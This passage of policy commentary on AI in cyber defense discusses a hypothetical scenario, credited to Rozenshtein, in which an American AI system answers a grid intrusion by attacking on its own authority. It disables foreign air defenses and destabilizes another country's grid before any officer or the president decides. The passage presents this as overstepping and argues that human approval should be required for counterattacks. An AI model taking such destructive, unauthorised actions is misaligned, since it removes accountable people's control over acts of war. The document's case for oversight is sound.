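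Much of cyber defense can wait, though it looks equally urgent. In a scenario from Rozenshtein, a foreign AI system probes the computers that run the eastern power grid at 3:47 a.m. An American system detects it within 30 milliseconds and predicts that blocking the intrusion would work only temporarily, so it attacks instead. Within three minutes it has disabled foreign air defenses and destabilized the attacker's power grid. A military officer learns of this at 3:51, and the president learns of it at breakfast.

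The system needed to act at machine speed only to protect the grid. It could have blocked the intrusion immediately and kept blocking it while officers woke the people who had to approve a counterattack. An hour-long block would have been enough. If the block failed sooner, the system could have disconnected some of the grid's computers, which would be disruptive but much less dangerous than attacking another country's air defenses.

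Hamilton wanted energy in the executive so that a president could decide quickly and answer for the decision. In this scenario the United States acts very quickly without the president deciding anything. Requiring human approval for the counterattack would slow it down and give the decision back to her.
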